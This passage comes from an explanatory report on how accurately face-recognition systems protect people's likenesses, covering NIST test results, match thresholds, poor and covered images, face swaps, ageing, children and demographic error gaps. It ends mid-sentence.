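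Results from July 2024 are similar. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) lists miss rates of 0.10% for SenseTime, 0.11% for Innovatrics, 0.12% for Idemia and 0.15% for NEC at an FPIR of one in 1,000, but gives no gallery size. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every mugshot test in a newer round, including the one with 12 million people, and that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company gave no miss rates.

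In NIST's 2021 tests, miss rates depended heavily on whether the threshold allowed one or three false alarms per 1,000 searches. Grother and colleagues found that the two most accurate algorithms missed few people until the threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to about one in 400 searches, after which their misses rose rapidly. At one false alarm in 1,000 searches, these two algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. With no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches.

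That bend starts just below three in 1,000. Algorithms have improved since 2021 and the bend may have moved, so ID Tech Wire's figures could be right for one in 1,000. But if they come from the usual setting of three in 1,000, an operator with a stricter target can't rely on them.

Misses rise so steeply at the strict end because the threshold has to separate the weakest true matches from the strongest false ones. Grother and colleagues calculate that an algorithm with one false alarm per 400 searches of 12 million people confuses only about one pair of people in five billion. At that level the false matches are mostly twins and lookalikes, who score as high as enrolled people whose photographs are old or poor. A few of the false matches were probably not errors, because some people were in the gallery under two identities. If an algorithm found the right face under the other name, NIST would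 count a false alarm. Misses therefore probably rise less steeply in reality than in the test.

These results are also for the best software and for posed photographs, which an attendant usually took. Grother and colleagues found that in a given test the miss rate could range from a few tenths of a percent to over 50%, depending on the algorithm. A venue that buys a cheap or outdated system can't assume it will perform as well as the best ones, and all systems are less accurate on difficult video.

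### Automatic matching and human review

Investigators who search without a threshold and review a fixed number of candidates, eight in Grother's example, can find people whom an automatic gate would miss. NIST (2019) found that, for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to tell from a false match, so a human had to decide. The gap between the 0.1% and the 3% to 5% in the 2021 results has the same explanation. The algorithm had usually ranked the right face first, but the threshold then removed it.

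Reviewing candidates by eye is a lot of work. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery, all eight candidates are wrong and the reviewer has to reject each one. Grother describes this as a false alarm rate of 100% for the algorithm. A platform that reviewed eight candidates for each of a million ads would need eight million comparisons to find its 100 scams. Grother and colleagues therefore say that a higher threshold becomes necessary when there are many searches and too few people to review the results.

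Human reviewers also make mistakes. According to Grother's summary of the research, software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. People may do better with somebody they know well, with twins, and at ruling out a match from a small feature such as a scar. YouTube's arrangement suits these strengths, since the presenter is judging her own face and remembers what she has filmed. An employee at a pub door comparing a passing stranger with an old photograph is in a much worse position.

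The Federation of American Scientists adds that the software tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where the reviewer is likely to struggle too. The federation counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face and arrested him without corroborating evidence.

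One compromise is to start with a strict threshold and relax it when there is a reason to. In Grother's example, a search with the face recognition company Clearview AI returns nothing at a threshold of 45. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two leads to investigate. The operator of a protective gate could offer something similar to people who suspect that fakes of them are circulating. YouTube, for example, could repeat the search at a lower threshold, but only on videos that mention the presenter by name. There would be few enough of these that even a loose threshold would produce a short list, which she could check herself.

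### Rite Aid and the cost of false alarms

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the chain's false matches to low-quality photographs, poor employee training and other choices about how to use the system, including installing it mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. The commission found higher false alarm rates in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

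Rite Aid also faced a low base rate, because most people who enter a pharmacy are not on a list of shoplifters. NIST describes the same situation for watchlists used at football stadiums, in counter-terrorism and to identify compulsive gamblers. Tens of thousands of people may pass the cameras each day, but almost none are on the list, so the false alarms affect bystanders.

Rite Aid could have spared many customers from false alarms by raising its match threshold, and the company itself would have borne the losses from the additional shoplifters it missed. A gambling venue or video platform also has reason to raise its threshold, to avoid angering customers and regulators, but the additional missed matches would harm the people it promised to protect.

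Regulators sometimes punish misses, as Victoria's did with Crown, but only when somebody notices them. Every false match at Rite Aid, by contrast, produced an alert. An operator that sets its threshold to avoid penalties will therefore probably set it too high to reliably recognise the people it has enrolled.

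## Poor images, covered faces and generated faces

Even a good algorithm gives some pictures of the right person a low score. The barred gambler who walked in with his head down scored 0.38, but a clear photograph of him facing the camera might have scored 0.80. The pub could get a better picture of him, or software that is more accurate on poor ones, instead of lowering its threshold.

### Why the right face scores low

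A face-recognition network works only from pixels, so anything that changes them can shift the template, even though the person is the same. A turned head hides one eye and half the mouth. Distance leaves few pixels for the face, movement blurs them, and compression discards fine detail. Dim light hides features, more on dark skin than on light skin. A hand, a microphone or a scarf covers part of the face. The years between two photographs also lower the match score, and some people alter their pictures to defeat the software.

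Recognizing faces is harder in video than in still photographs because people in video usually do not pose. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) explain in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* that software has to find each face and follow it from frame to frame while the person moves, turns away or passes behind somebody else. Some people never give the camera a usable view because they are looking at a phone or standing behind somebody taller, so even a perfectly designed system would miss part of a crowd. A venue can move its cameras or add lights, but YouTube and Meta have to work with whatever footage people upload.

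### How far the capture envelope stretches

In his talk, Grother drew the capture envelope tightly. One slide put the head within 8 degrees of upright and within 5 degrees of facing the camera. His full list of conditions for a search that always succeeds was:

- The operator uses a recent, leading algorithm.
- The person is in the gallery.
- The reference photograph is no more than "X years old" (he left the number open).
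- Nobody has manipulated the image.
- The image has few quality problems.

He added exceptions for twins, covered faces, attacks, demographic differences and the details of each application. He attributed the remaining errors to very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury.

The best algorithms can now recognize faces turned well beyond those angles. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it using other photos of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when his head was turned 50 or 60 degrees, his face was in shadow, or he wore sunglasses. By 2026, algorithms could do the same with a full profile. Three photos still caused problems. With one, his portrait did not appear among the top 50 candidates. With another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15. With the third, it ranked first but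 had a weak score, which a strict gate would reject.

This case involved only one man with a good portrait, so it can't establish a miss rate, but it suggests that shadow or sunglasses alone no longer prevent the best software from recognizing a face.

### When a poor image matches a stranger

Poor images also cause false matches. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tested ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition model, on progressively smaller face images, using a threshold meant to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

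| Pixels between the eyes | Pairs of one person correctly matched | Pairs of different people wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 6% |
| 20 | 100% | 3% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 97% | 6% |
| 5 | 19% | 66% |

With five pixels between the eyes, ArcFace matched images of two strangers more often than two images of the same person. People had done far worse than ArcFace on larger faces but did better on these. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 32 pairs of each kind, so they are rough, and the false matches at 30 pixels suggest that the strangers looked more alike than random pairs would. But the jump from a few percent to 66% is too large for the small sample to explain.

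Grother showed a similar effect for turned heads. As the angle grew, the software missed more genuine pairs and wrongly matched more strangers. One likely reason is that the template of a blurred or sideways face reflects the blur or angle as much as the person, and images of different people can have the same blur or angle.

Besides raising the threshold, an operator can check image quality first and keep very poor images out of the network, as Grother recommends. This works well at a border gate, where the machine can prompt the traveller to look up and try again. A video platform can't get a sharper clip from a scammer, so an image that fails the quality check leaves the presenter as unprotected as a missed match would.

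### NIST's test of faces in video

NIST ran its second large test of face search in video in 2024. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports that 11 developers, including Idemia, NEC and Innovatrics, submitted 31 algorithms. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta did not take part, so the test did not directly measure the software behind their gates.

NIST built most galleries from still photographs and searched them with video clips of one or more people. The software had to find each face, follow it, pick the most useful frames and return a ranked list of candidates. It might lose someone partway through a clip and search for them again as a new person. NIST counted the person as found if any of those searches returned the right name at or above the threshold.

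Everybody else in the gallery who appeared in a clip counted as a miss, including people whose faces the software never detected. This is the right way to count for a protective gate, because it makes no difference to the presenter which step failed. A test that starts from cropped faces omits detection failures and makes the software look better.

The 2024 test reused datasets from 2015, so the two sets of results are comparable:

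| Footage | People in gallery | Minutes of video | False alarms allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 7,995 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 2,883 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 600 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Celebrities in news footage | 935 | 699 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

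These are the best results for each dataset, and Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm makes a large difference. NIST also added long-range footage. With cooperative subjects and a long lens, software could still recognise people at 300 metres, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

The celebrity clips are the closest match to what a likeness gate has to search. The best algorithm missed 62% of the celebrities in 2015 and 20% in 2024. The 2024 figure is still four times the miss rate on the airport concourse, even though the concourse search used a gallery about 50 times larger and a stricter threshold. That threshold allowed only ten false alarms in 48 hours of video, compared with 100 in under 12 hours for the celebrities.

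Hom and colleagues blame the footage. Celebrities in the news often have their heads turned far to the side, and NIST enrolled them from images that were just as uncontrolled. The 2017 report notes that television crews have good cameras and lighting but set them up for appearance rather than for face recognition software.

The 20% figure doesn't apply directly to YouTube. A scam video usually shows the presenter talking into the camera, which is easier than a clip of an actor leaving a restaurant, and YouTube's selfie video should be a better reference than a news clip. But 100 false alarms in 699 minutes is about one every seven minutes. A platform that searched a million hours of video at that rate would get more than eight million false alarms, even with only 935 people enrolled. It would have to set a much stricter threshold and accept more misses. NIST's clips were genuine, so the results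 don't show whether software recognises a person in a fake.

More detailed results are overdue. NIST's project page, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), gave early 2025 as the latest date for a public report, and in April 2025 Hom and colleagues expected it by that September. The page still listed no report in May 2026, which leaves the slides from their talk as the main public record. The slides give the best miss rate for each dataset but not the full results of all 31 algorithms, so a venue can't use them to look up a product before buying it.

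### Covered faces

In a test published in July 2020, NIST digitally drew masks onto photographs and compared them one to one with uncovered faces. The most accurate algorithms, all from before the pandemic, failed to match about 5% of the masked faces, compared with 0.3% of the uncovered ones, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%. Developers then adapted their software to masks, and in later rounds, which ran into 2022, NIST found that some had cut these errors sharply.

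Recent results on sunglasses and scarves look better than they are. *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression* (2025) reports recognition rates of 99.4% for people in sunglasses and 96.1% for people in scarves. The test used only 120 people, with eight uncovered pictures of each, and the software had to pick which of them a covered face belonged to. It never had to reject a stranger, so it needed no threshold. A gate does need one, and it fails to recognize people whose match scores fall below it. The older methods in the same comparison lost far more accuracy with scarves than with sunglasses, which fits the idea that the amount of face left visible matters most.

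Another approach is to vary the threshold with how much of the face is covered. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026), a model that focuses on the area around the eyes, estimates the covering in each picture and adjusts its threshold to match. It gave nearly every masked face an estimate between 0.43 and 0.52, so the threshold hardly changed. The developers attribute this to a lack of data, because it is difficult to get pictures of the same person in several coverings that hide different amounts of the face. The same shortage makes it hard to test how a gate would handle a customer in a cap, glasses and a high collar.

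### Face swaps and personalised portraits

Even a bad photograph is a record of the person, but face generators vary widely in how much of a person's likeness they preserve.

In *MYSTIQUE*, Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) compared nine face-swapping tools, including their own. They gave each tool 24 photographs of a target person and had it put that person's face into a picture of somebody else. They then used ArcFace to measure how similar the result was to 24 other photographs of the target, and repeated this for 240 targets. A real photograph of the target scored 0.677. Seven tools averaged between 0.49 and 0.60, FaceDancer scored 0.394, and InSwapper scored 0.715, higher than a real photograph.

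All nine averages are above 0.356, the threshold in *Peepers & Pixels*, so a gate with that threshold would probably catch many of these swaps. It might still miss a good share of FaceDancer's, which average 0.394, because many of those images could score below the threshold. Scores from two versions of ArcFace can also be on somewhat different scales, and a gate with a large gallery would need a stricter threshold.

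The scores also depend on how many photographs the faker has. Going from one photograph to 24 raised the score by 0.134 for MYSTIQUE and by 0.059 to 0.109 for the other tools that could combine several. Fakes of a television presenter with many photographs online should therefore score higher than fakes of a pharmacist made from the one picture on her shop's website, but the pharmacist's customers may still believe the lower-scoring fakes.

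Personalised image generators, which make new pictures of a person from reference photographs, vary even more. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 50 people, averaging the scores of three face-recognition models. The similarity between the generated picture and the original ranged from 0.327 for PhotoMaker and 0.336 for BLIP-Diffusion to 0.673 for InfiniteYou and 0.675 for Infinite-ID. These figures don't give a miss rate, because an average over three models has no match threshold. But the same gate could easily find most fakes from one generator and few from another, and its operator would not know which generator the next scammer will use.

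### Makeup filters and cartoon portraits

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, measured match rates with gates such as Meta's scam-ad matching in mind. They used AI tools to add makeup to photographs of 100 people and to turn photographs of 50 others into anime portraits. They set ArcFace's threshold on ordinary photographs and used the same threshold for the altered images.

| Images | Right person ranked first | Matched at one false match in 1,000 | Matched at one false match in 10,000 |
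|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup, main tool | 87% | 75% | 57% |
| Makeup, second tool | 91% | 70% | 41% |
| Anime, main tool | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| Anime, three other tools | 79% | 64% | 52% |

At the stricter threshold, ArcFace missed 43% of the faces with makeup from the main tool, although it ranked the right person first for 87% of them. The ranking was easier than a real search because it included only 152 people, but much of the loss still came from the threshold, as it did in NIST's mugshot tests. On a platform with 10,000 people enrolled, a false match rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false alarm in about 63% of searches for strangers, so the operator would need an even stricter threshold and would miss more faces.

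Dai and colleagues tried three programs that remove makeup before the comparison. One raised the match rate from 57% to 75%, but the other two lowered it, in one case to 24%. Retraining the whole of ArcFace on images with makeup lowered the match rate to 47%. Their own method adds a small correcting module to the network and leaves the rest unchanged, so the operator can keep the templates already in the gallery. It raised the match rate to 88% for makeup and 93% for anime. On images from tools it had not seen in training, which a platform should expect to receive, it reached only 52% and 60%.

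### Where people and software disagree

A likeness does harm when viewers recognise it, whatever score the recognition software gives it. Dai and colleagues assume that people still recognise the faces in such portraits, but they did not test this.

In *StyleID*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned photographs into ten styles, including watercolour and anime, at seven strengths. They asked 70 participants whether a photograph and a stylised picture showed the same person. The results from face-recognition models often differed from the participants' answers. Some models treated a change of colour or texture as a change of person, while others missed an exaggerated face shape that did change the likeness. The researchers kept only the answers that people got right, so their benchmark can show where software does worse than people but not where it does better.

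People also stop recognising the person once the style is strong enough. In a second experiment, 72 people chose which of two stylised pictures showed the person in a photograph. As the style got stronger, their accuracy fell steeply with one generator and gradually with two others, and it also varied between styles. Some of the portraits that a gate misses would therefore be unrecognisable to the public too, and missing those does little harm. A miss rate measured against the generator's source photograph, like the one in Dai and colleagues' test, counts them together with missed portraits that people would recognise.

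People can also see a closer likeness in an image that a recognition model scores lower. Cheng and colleagues asked 42 people which of two face swaps looked more like the target. Participants chose MYSTIQUE's over InSwapper's in 98% of trials, although InSwapper had the higher ArcFace score. InSwapper had kept much of the jawline of the person whose face it replaced, which viewers notice and recognition models largely ignore. MYSTIQUE's developers ran the study, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately, but 98% is a wide margin. Face-swapping tools could become more convincing to viewers without becoming any easier for a gate to match.

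*AlignFace* (2026) describes a similarity measure trained on people's ratings of faces, which follows human opinion more closely than the measures its developers compared it with. A measure that agrees with people about which faces are more alike can still make a poor gate. Yun and colleagues trained their own model this way, and when Dai and colleagues tested it on anime portraits, it ranked the right person first 96% of the time. At the strict threshold, it matched only 38% of the portraits, half as many as the ordinary ArcFace. It ordered the candidates well but did not separate the right person's scores far enough from strangers'.

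Faces in paintings are similarly hard to recognize. *ArtFace* (2025), on identifying the sitters in historical portraits, attributes much of the difficulty to the shortage of labelled examples and to the way painters interpret faces.

Generated faces can also match people whom nobody meant to depict. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) searched sets of artificial faces for real people, using a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000. It found many apparent matches, even to photographs the generator had never used, and the number varied greatly with the recognition model. An AI-made stock face in an honest advertisement could therefore set off a false alarm.

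## Ageing adults and growing children

Even a perfect reference photograph goes out of date as the person ages. If the cooking presenter enrols at 35 and never renews her template, the gate will still compare new videos with her face at 35 when she is 50. Better cameras and lighting can't prevent this, and it affects everybody in the gallery.

### How a slow fall becomes a rising miss rate

Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017), in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, measured how fast scores fall, using police photographs of repeat offenders. One set came from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, and held 147,784 pictures of 18,007 adults. Another, from the Michigan State Police, covered 9,572 adults. Each person's pictures spanned at least five years. The researchers compared a person's earliest picture with all the later ones and fitted a straight line to the scores:

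score = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × years + e

Here a is the average starting score and b is the average change per year. The terms aᵢ and bᵢ let the line for person i start higher or lower than average and fall faster or slower. The last term, e, is the scatter from one photograph to the next.

In Florida the average score fell by 0.14 standard deviations a year, or one standard deviation in seven years. In Michigan the same decline took 9.3 years. The rate varied between people, and the fitted lines imply that about 95% of the Florida group lost between 0.03 and 0.26 standard deviations a year. The scatter in scores was equal to about four years of average ageing, so a good new photograph can score higher than a bad one taken years earlier. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which scores varied more within a day than between days but still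 declined gradually.

Misses rise at an uneven rate even when scores fall steadily. Suppose enrolled people's scores form a bell curve, and the whole curve shifts down at the Florida rate while the threshold stays fixed. At first, Gate A misses 2% of people and Gate B, which has better software, misses 0.1%.

| Years since enrolment | Gate A misses | Gate B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
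| 3.5 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 15% | 2% |
| 10.5 | 29% | 6% |
| 14 | 48% | 14% |

Misses are rare at first because few people score near the threshold, and they multiply as the most common scores reach it. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the table illustrates the general pattern and is not a forecast.

The gap between the two gates resembles what Deb and colleagues found when they compared two versions of one company's algorithm. At a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000, the fitted lines of 99% of people stayed above the threshold for 6.5 years with the older version and 10.5 years with the newer one. The newer version's scores fell slightly faster as people aged, but it lasted longer because it separated pictures of one person from pictures of strangers more widely, so people started further above the threshold.

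A stricter threshold shortens the time before a gate stops recognising people as they age. With the older version, 99% of people stayed above the threshold for 8.5 years when it allowed one false match in 1,000, and for 6.5 years when it allowed one in 10,000. A gate with thousands of people enrolled needs a stricter threshold than either, so it would start to reject them sooner. Some pairs of photos fail early at either threshold. Deb and colleagues show two mugshots of one person, at 19 and 25, that scored 0.41 with the newer version, below both the looser threshold of 0.42 and the stricter one of 0.49.

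### Adults in NIST's tests

In NIST's 2021 mugshot tests, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with 10.3 million newer photographs, taken up to 18 years later. Every algorithm missed more people as the interval grew, but the most accurate ones made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones did after four. The researchers also note that drug use can speed up facial ageing.

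Software has improved since then. Algorithms have found Grother's 2004 portrait among 12 million people by searching with a driving licence picture taken 17 years later. Old software is a much bigger risk. Slides from 2024 by Grother, Ngan and Watson show that Rank One Computing, a Denver company, cut its miss rate from 31% to under 0.3% between 2018 and 2023, with a gallery of 1.6 million and one false alarm per 100 searches. That test was not specifically about ageing, but accurate algorithms tolerate ageing better, so a venue that installed cameras in 2018 and never updated their software probably loses its older enrolments much faster than it needs to.

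NIST has two ongoing tests that compare photographs taken years apart, one using mugshots at least 12 years apart and the other using border photographs at least 10 years apart. In February 2023, NEC led the first and CloudWalk the second, according to Biometric Update, which gives no miss rates for either. Idemia led the main mugshot test that month but neither of these, so a buyer who looks only at the main test may not get the best software for old photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reports that NIST plans to extend the intervals to 20 years.

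The 2024 slides give figures for border photographs from a test in which NIST enrolled 1.6 million air travellers and ran 3.8 million searches with pictures taken 10 to 15 years later. Misses rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment. Algorithms were most accurate on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and least accurate on teenagers. In searches ten years after enrolment, a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. These figures appear to be for teenagers, because the same slide says that men are easier to recognise except in their teens. Some other algorithms did much better.

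An adult enrolled ten years ago with a good photograph has probably lost little protection if the gate uses current software. The loss should be larger when the probe image is also poor, because ageing and blur both lower the match score. A presenter in a compressed clip starts closer to the match threshold than the people in NIST's mugshots and border photographs, who face the camera, and ten years of ageing could push the score below it.

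### Why children are harder

A child's face changes faster than an adult's because its bones and soft tissue are still growing. *Face Recognition In Children* (Bahmani and Schuckers, 2022) found that match scores had fallen measurably after six months with all three algorithms tested.

The longest record comes from schools that work with Clarkson University in New York State. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) used photographs of 330 children aged 3 to 18, whom the team photographed every six months over eight years. The study used MagFace, an openly available model, to compare pictures of the same child, with the threshold fixed at one false match in 1,000.

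| Time between the two photographs | Comparisons that missed the child |
|---|---|
| 6 months to 2 years | 1.5% |
| 2.5 to 4 years | 4.3% |
| 4.5 to 6 years | 12.8% |
| 6.5 to 8 years | 28.7% |

These figures are averages over five groups by age at enrolment. The last row is the least certain because it is based on 157 children, only four of them in the oldest group. Weighting the groups by size gives almost the same figure, about 28%. The youngest group, enrolled at ages 3 to 5, had the highest miss rate after the longest interval, at 37% of comparisons, but that figure comes from 20 children.

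Conditions in the study favoured the software, because children faced a good camera in steady light and the team removed very blurred pictures. The threshold was also far too loose for a gallery of thousands. When Singh and colleagues allowed one false match in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, misses across all intervals rose from 4.5% to 17.8%.

The older FaceNet model recognised about 84% of children after one year and 60% after three in *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017), a study of 919 children cited by Singh and colleagues. MagFace is much more reliable over the first few years, but it still fails in more than a quarter of comparisons after eight years.

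Face recognition works poorly on babies and toddlers when the photos are taken months apart. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, followed 30 children aged up to three over 24 months. For babies enrolled before six months, the best model matched only 30.7% of pairs taken up to four months apart, and 14.9% after 20 to 24 months. For children enrolled between two and a half and three, the figures were 64.7% and 51.1%. Within a single session every model matched more than 90% of pairs, so a test that photographs each child on one day would miss the problem.

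Young children look more alike than adults do, so a stranger's face scores higher against a child's enrolled photograph, while growth lowers the child's own score. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse siblings who look alike, and children under 13, whose features may not be fully developed. Adult siblings can also be confused. NIST enrolled its scientist Mei Ngan among 12 million mugshots and searched with a photograph of her sister, and ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with a low score. A threshold low enough to recognise a child six years after enrolment might also accept the child's brother.

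As children grow, some body features remain easier to match than faces. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, reports that children's irises change little over time, and that fingerprints scaled by software to account for growth still matched 99.3% of the time seven and a half years after a child enrolled at four. That may help a clinic that keeps vaccination records, but a platform can't take a fingerprint from an uploaded video.

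Children are therefore hard to match even where an operator lets them enrol, and YouTube does not admit anyone under 18. A system that searches for missing children must also rely on reference photographs taken before the child disappeared. If a child goes missing at four and appears in a picture at eleven, the comparison spans the interval at which Singh and colleagues' software missed 37% of the youngest group. Hossain and colleagues suggest using face recognition here only to produce leads for human reviewers, who can look at candidates who score below any threshold.

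### Renewing the reference photograph

Grother did not settle how old a reference photograph may be. Ten years seems tolerable for adults with current software if the pictures are good. Bahmani and Schuckers suggest that recognition of school-age children may be feasible for up to three years after the reference photograph is taken.

Grother and colleagues consider scheduled re-capture, such as when a state reissues passports, the only way to mitigate ageing. The team behind the older 6.5-year figure wanted to know, among other things, when identity documents need renewing (MSUToday, 2017).

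Singh and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much renewing the reference photograph would help. If pictures of a child appear evenly over eight years, a gate using their software and threshold, with one photograph from the start, would miss about 12% of them. Renewing the photograph after four years would cut that to about 3%, and renewing it every two years would cut it to about 1.5%.

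An operator could also keep several references per person. NIST compared galleries holding one recent mugshot per person with galleries holding all of a person's earlier mugshots. After it removed faulty images, such as tattoos and faces on T-shirts, the single recent mugshot gave better accuracy. The same is probably true for a camera at a pub door, since it only has to recognise gamblers at their current age.

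With uploaded videos, however, a scammer can build a fake from a clip recorded 15 years ago, so the face may resemble the presenter as she looked then. Replacing her old template with a new one could make such a fake harder to catch. A video platform therefore has more reason to keep references from several ages, particularly for a young adult whose childhood pictures are still online. NIST's comparison doesn't show how much this would help, because its probe images were newer than its references.

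The third option is to improve the software. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) retrained MagFace on photographs of 80% of the children in the Clarkson collection and tested it on the rest. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

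| Software | After 6 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original MagFace | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Retrained on real photographs | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Retrained on real photographs and 3,500 artificial faces | 0.07% | 0.98% |

Hossain and Schuckers believe that the artificial faces helped by filling in ages between the real sessions. That is doubtful, because they discarded any artificial face that closely resembled a real child in the training set, so the remaining faces cannot show those children at other ages. The 0.98% equal error rate also corresponds to a very loose threshold, at which nearly one in 100 comparisons between different children would be a false match. The test therefore doesn't show how many children a strict gate would miss.

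Retraining also helped with toddlers. Hossain and colleagues trained a further network to ignore differences between sessions, which raised the match rate for the oldest toddlers after 20 to 24 months from 51.1% to 63.6%. They tested it on only about six of their 30 children, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Parents may reasonably object that renewal means collecting more biometric data about children. A child photographed every two years from the age of six will have had five face scans by 14, and a leak of the whole series would expose more than a leak of one old picture. Deleting each template when it is replaced keeps the amount of stored data constant, but it removes the protection against fakes made from older pictures. Operators also have a technical reason to keep the photographs, because a new algorithm cannot use an old algorithm's templates and must compute new ones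 from the images.

Better software reduces the need for renewal, but training it requires photographs of children. The Clarkson researchers collected theirs from a few hundred children, with parental consent and ethics approval. Asking a small group of volunteers for many photographs seems easier to justify than asking every enrolled child for them, provided the improved model works on children elsewhere.

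The objection applies less to renewing a template than to keeping an old one. If a template made when a girl was six no longer matches her at 14, it gives her little protection against new pictures of herself, yet the operator still holds data about her face. An expiry date with a reminder to renew would either restore the protection or remove the data. YouTube's three-year limit runs from the last sign-in, and Meta's yearly recomputation uses the same pictures, so neither does this.

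Some people's match scores fall much faster than others', so an operator need not renew everyone's template on the same schedule. YouTube could compare a presenter's template with the face in her new uploads, and ask her for a new selfie video when the scores approach the threshold. A gambling venue has no similar supply of new pictures, because barred gamblers are supposed to stay away. Its only practical option is to renew their templates on a fixed date, and someone has to persuade them to come back and be photographed.

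## Unequal error rates between demographic groups

A gate can protect two people unequally even if they enrol on the same day with equally good photographs. A difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age or origin is a demographic differential. NIST prefers this term to "bias", which has several meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering. The rates of false matches and misses both vary between groups, but for different reasons, and a group with more of one error does not always have more of the other.

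### Why the two errors differ

False match rates differ between demographic groups even when every picture is a good portrait. An algorithm trained on few faces from one part of the world may be worse at telling those faces apart. Two strangers from that region then get a higher similarity score than two strangers from elsewhere, so more such pairs reach the threshold. Most algorithms produce more false matches for women, East Asian and African people, and the oldest and youngest people. According to slides by Grother (2021), some Chinese algorithms instead produce more false matches on European faces, which fits with training data being the cause.

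False match rates can vary greatly between demographic groups. NIST reports results for a one-to-one algorithm whose threshold was meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. All the images were well-lit frontal portraits.

Misses depend much more on the photograph. According to NIST, for example, a camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and one that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people photographs their faces at an angle. A careful photographer avoids both problems, so the differences in misses are small when people pose for the camera, but a venue's camera or a scammer's video has no photographer to do this.

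*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested the effect of image quality by degrading pictures of artificial faces in steps. As the pictures got worse, the gap in false matches between groups narrowed and the gap in misses widened, with Asian and Black women missed more often. Artificial faces may not behave exactly like photographs. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta and Pangelinan, 2023) found that blur and low resolution can sharply raise false alarms in a search. In its tests, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people. According to NIST, poor pictures may widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm.

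### NIST's tests of searches

NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in face recognition in December 2019. According to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), it used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases and was the first study to examine these differences in one-to-many searches. None of the images came from social media or video surveillance. For photographs that recorded only country of birth, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, so that country of birth could stand in for ethnicity.

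The current search test, which NIST last updated in December 2025, uses a gallery of 349,746 adults photographed at border crossings. NIST searches it with 858,098 higher-quality pictures from immigration application offices. The eight groups are women and men born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe.

NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. With one example algorithm, this false positive identification rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women (roughly 40% of searches) and about 19 times higher for West African women (roughly 4%).

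These ratios describe the gallery as well as the algorithm. It holds far more East Asian women than West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to hit a lookalike. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region in the gallery gives a rough false match rate per comparison:

| Women born in | Number in gallery | FPIR, relative to Eastern Europe | False match rate per comparison, relative to Eastern Europe |
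|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 19 | about 50 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 200 | about 60 |

The algorithm is therefore almost as bad at telling West African women apart as East Asian women, although the false alarm rates differ tenfold. (At an FPIR as high as 40% the division is too rough, and the exact formula gives about 75 for East Asian women.)

In general, the rate for group i depends on everybody in the gallery:

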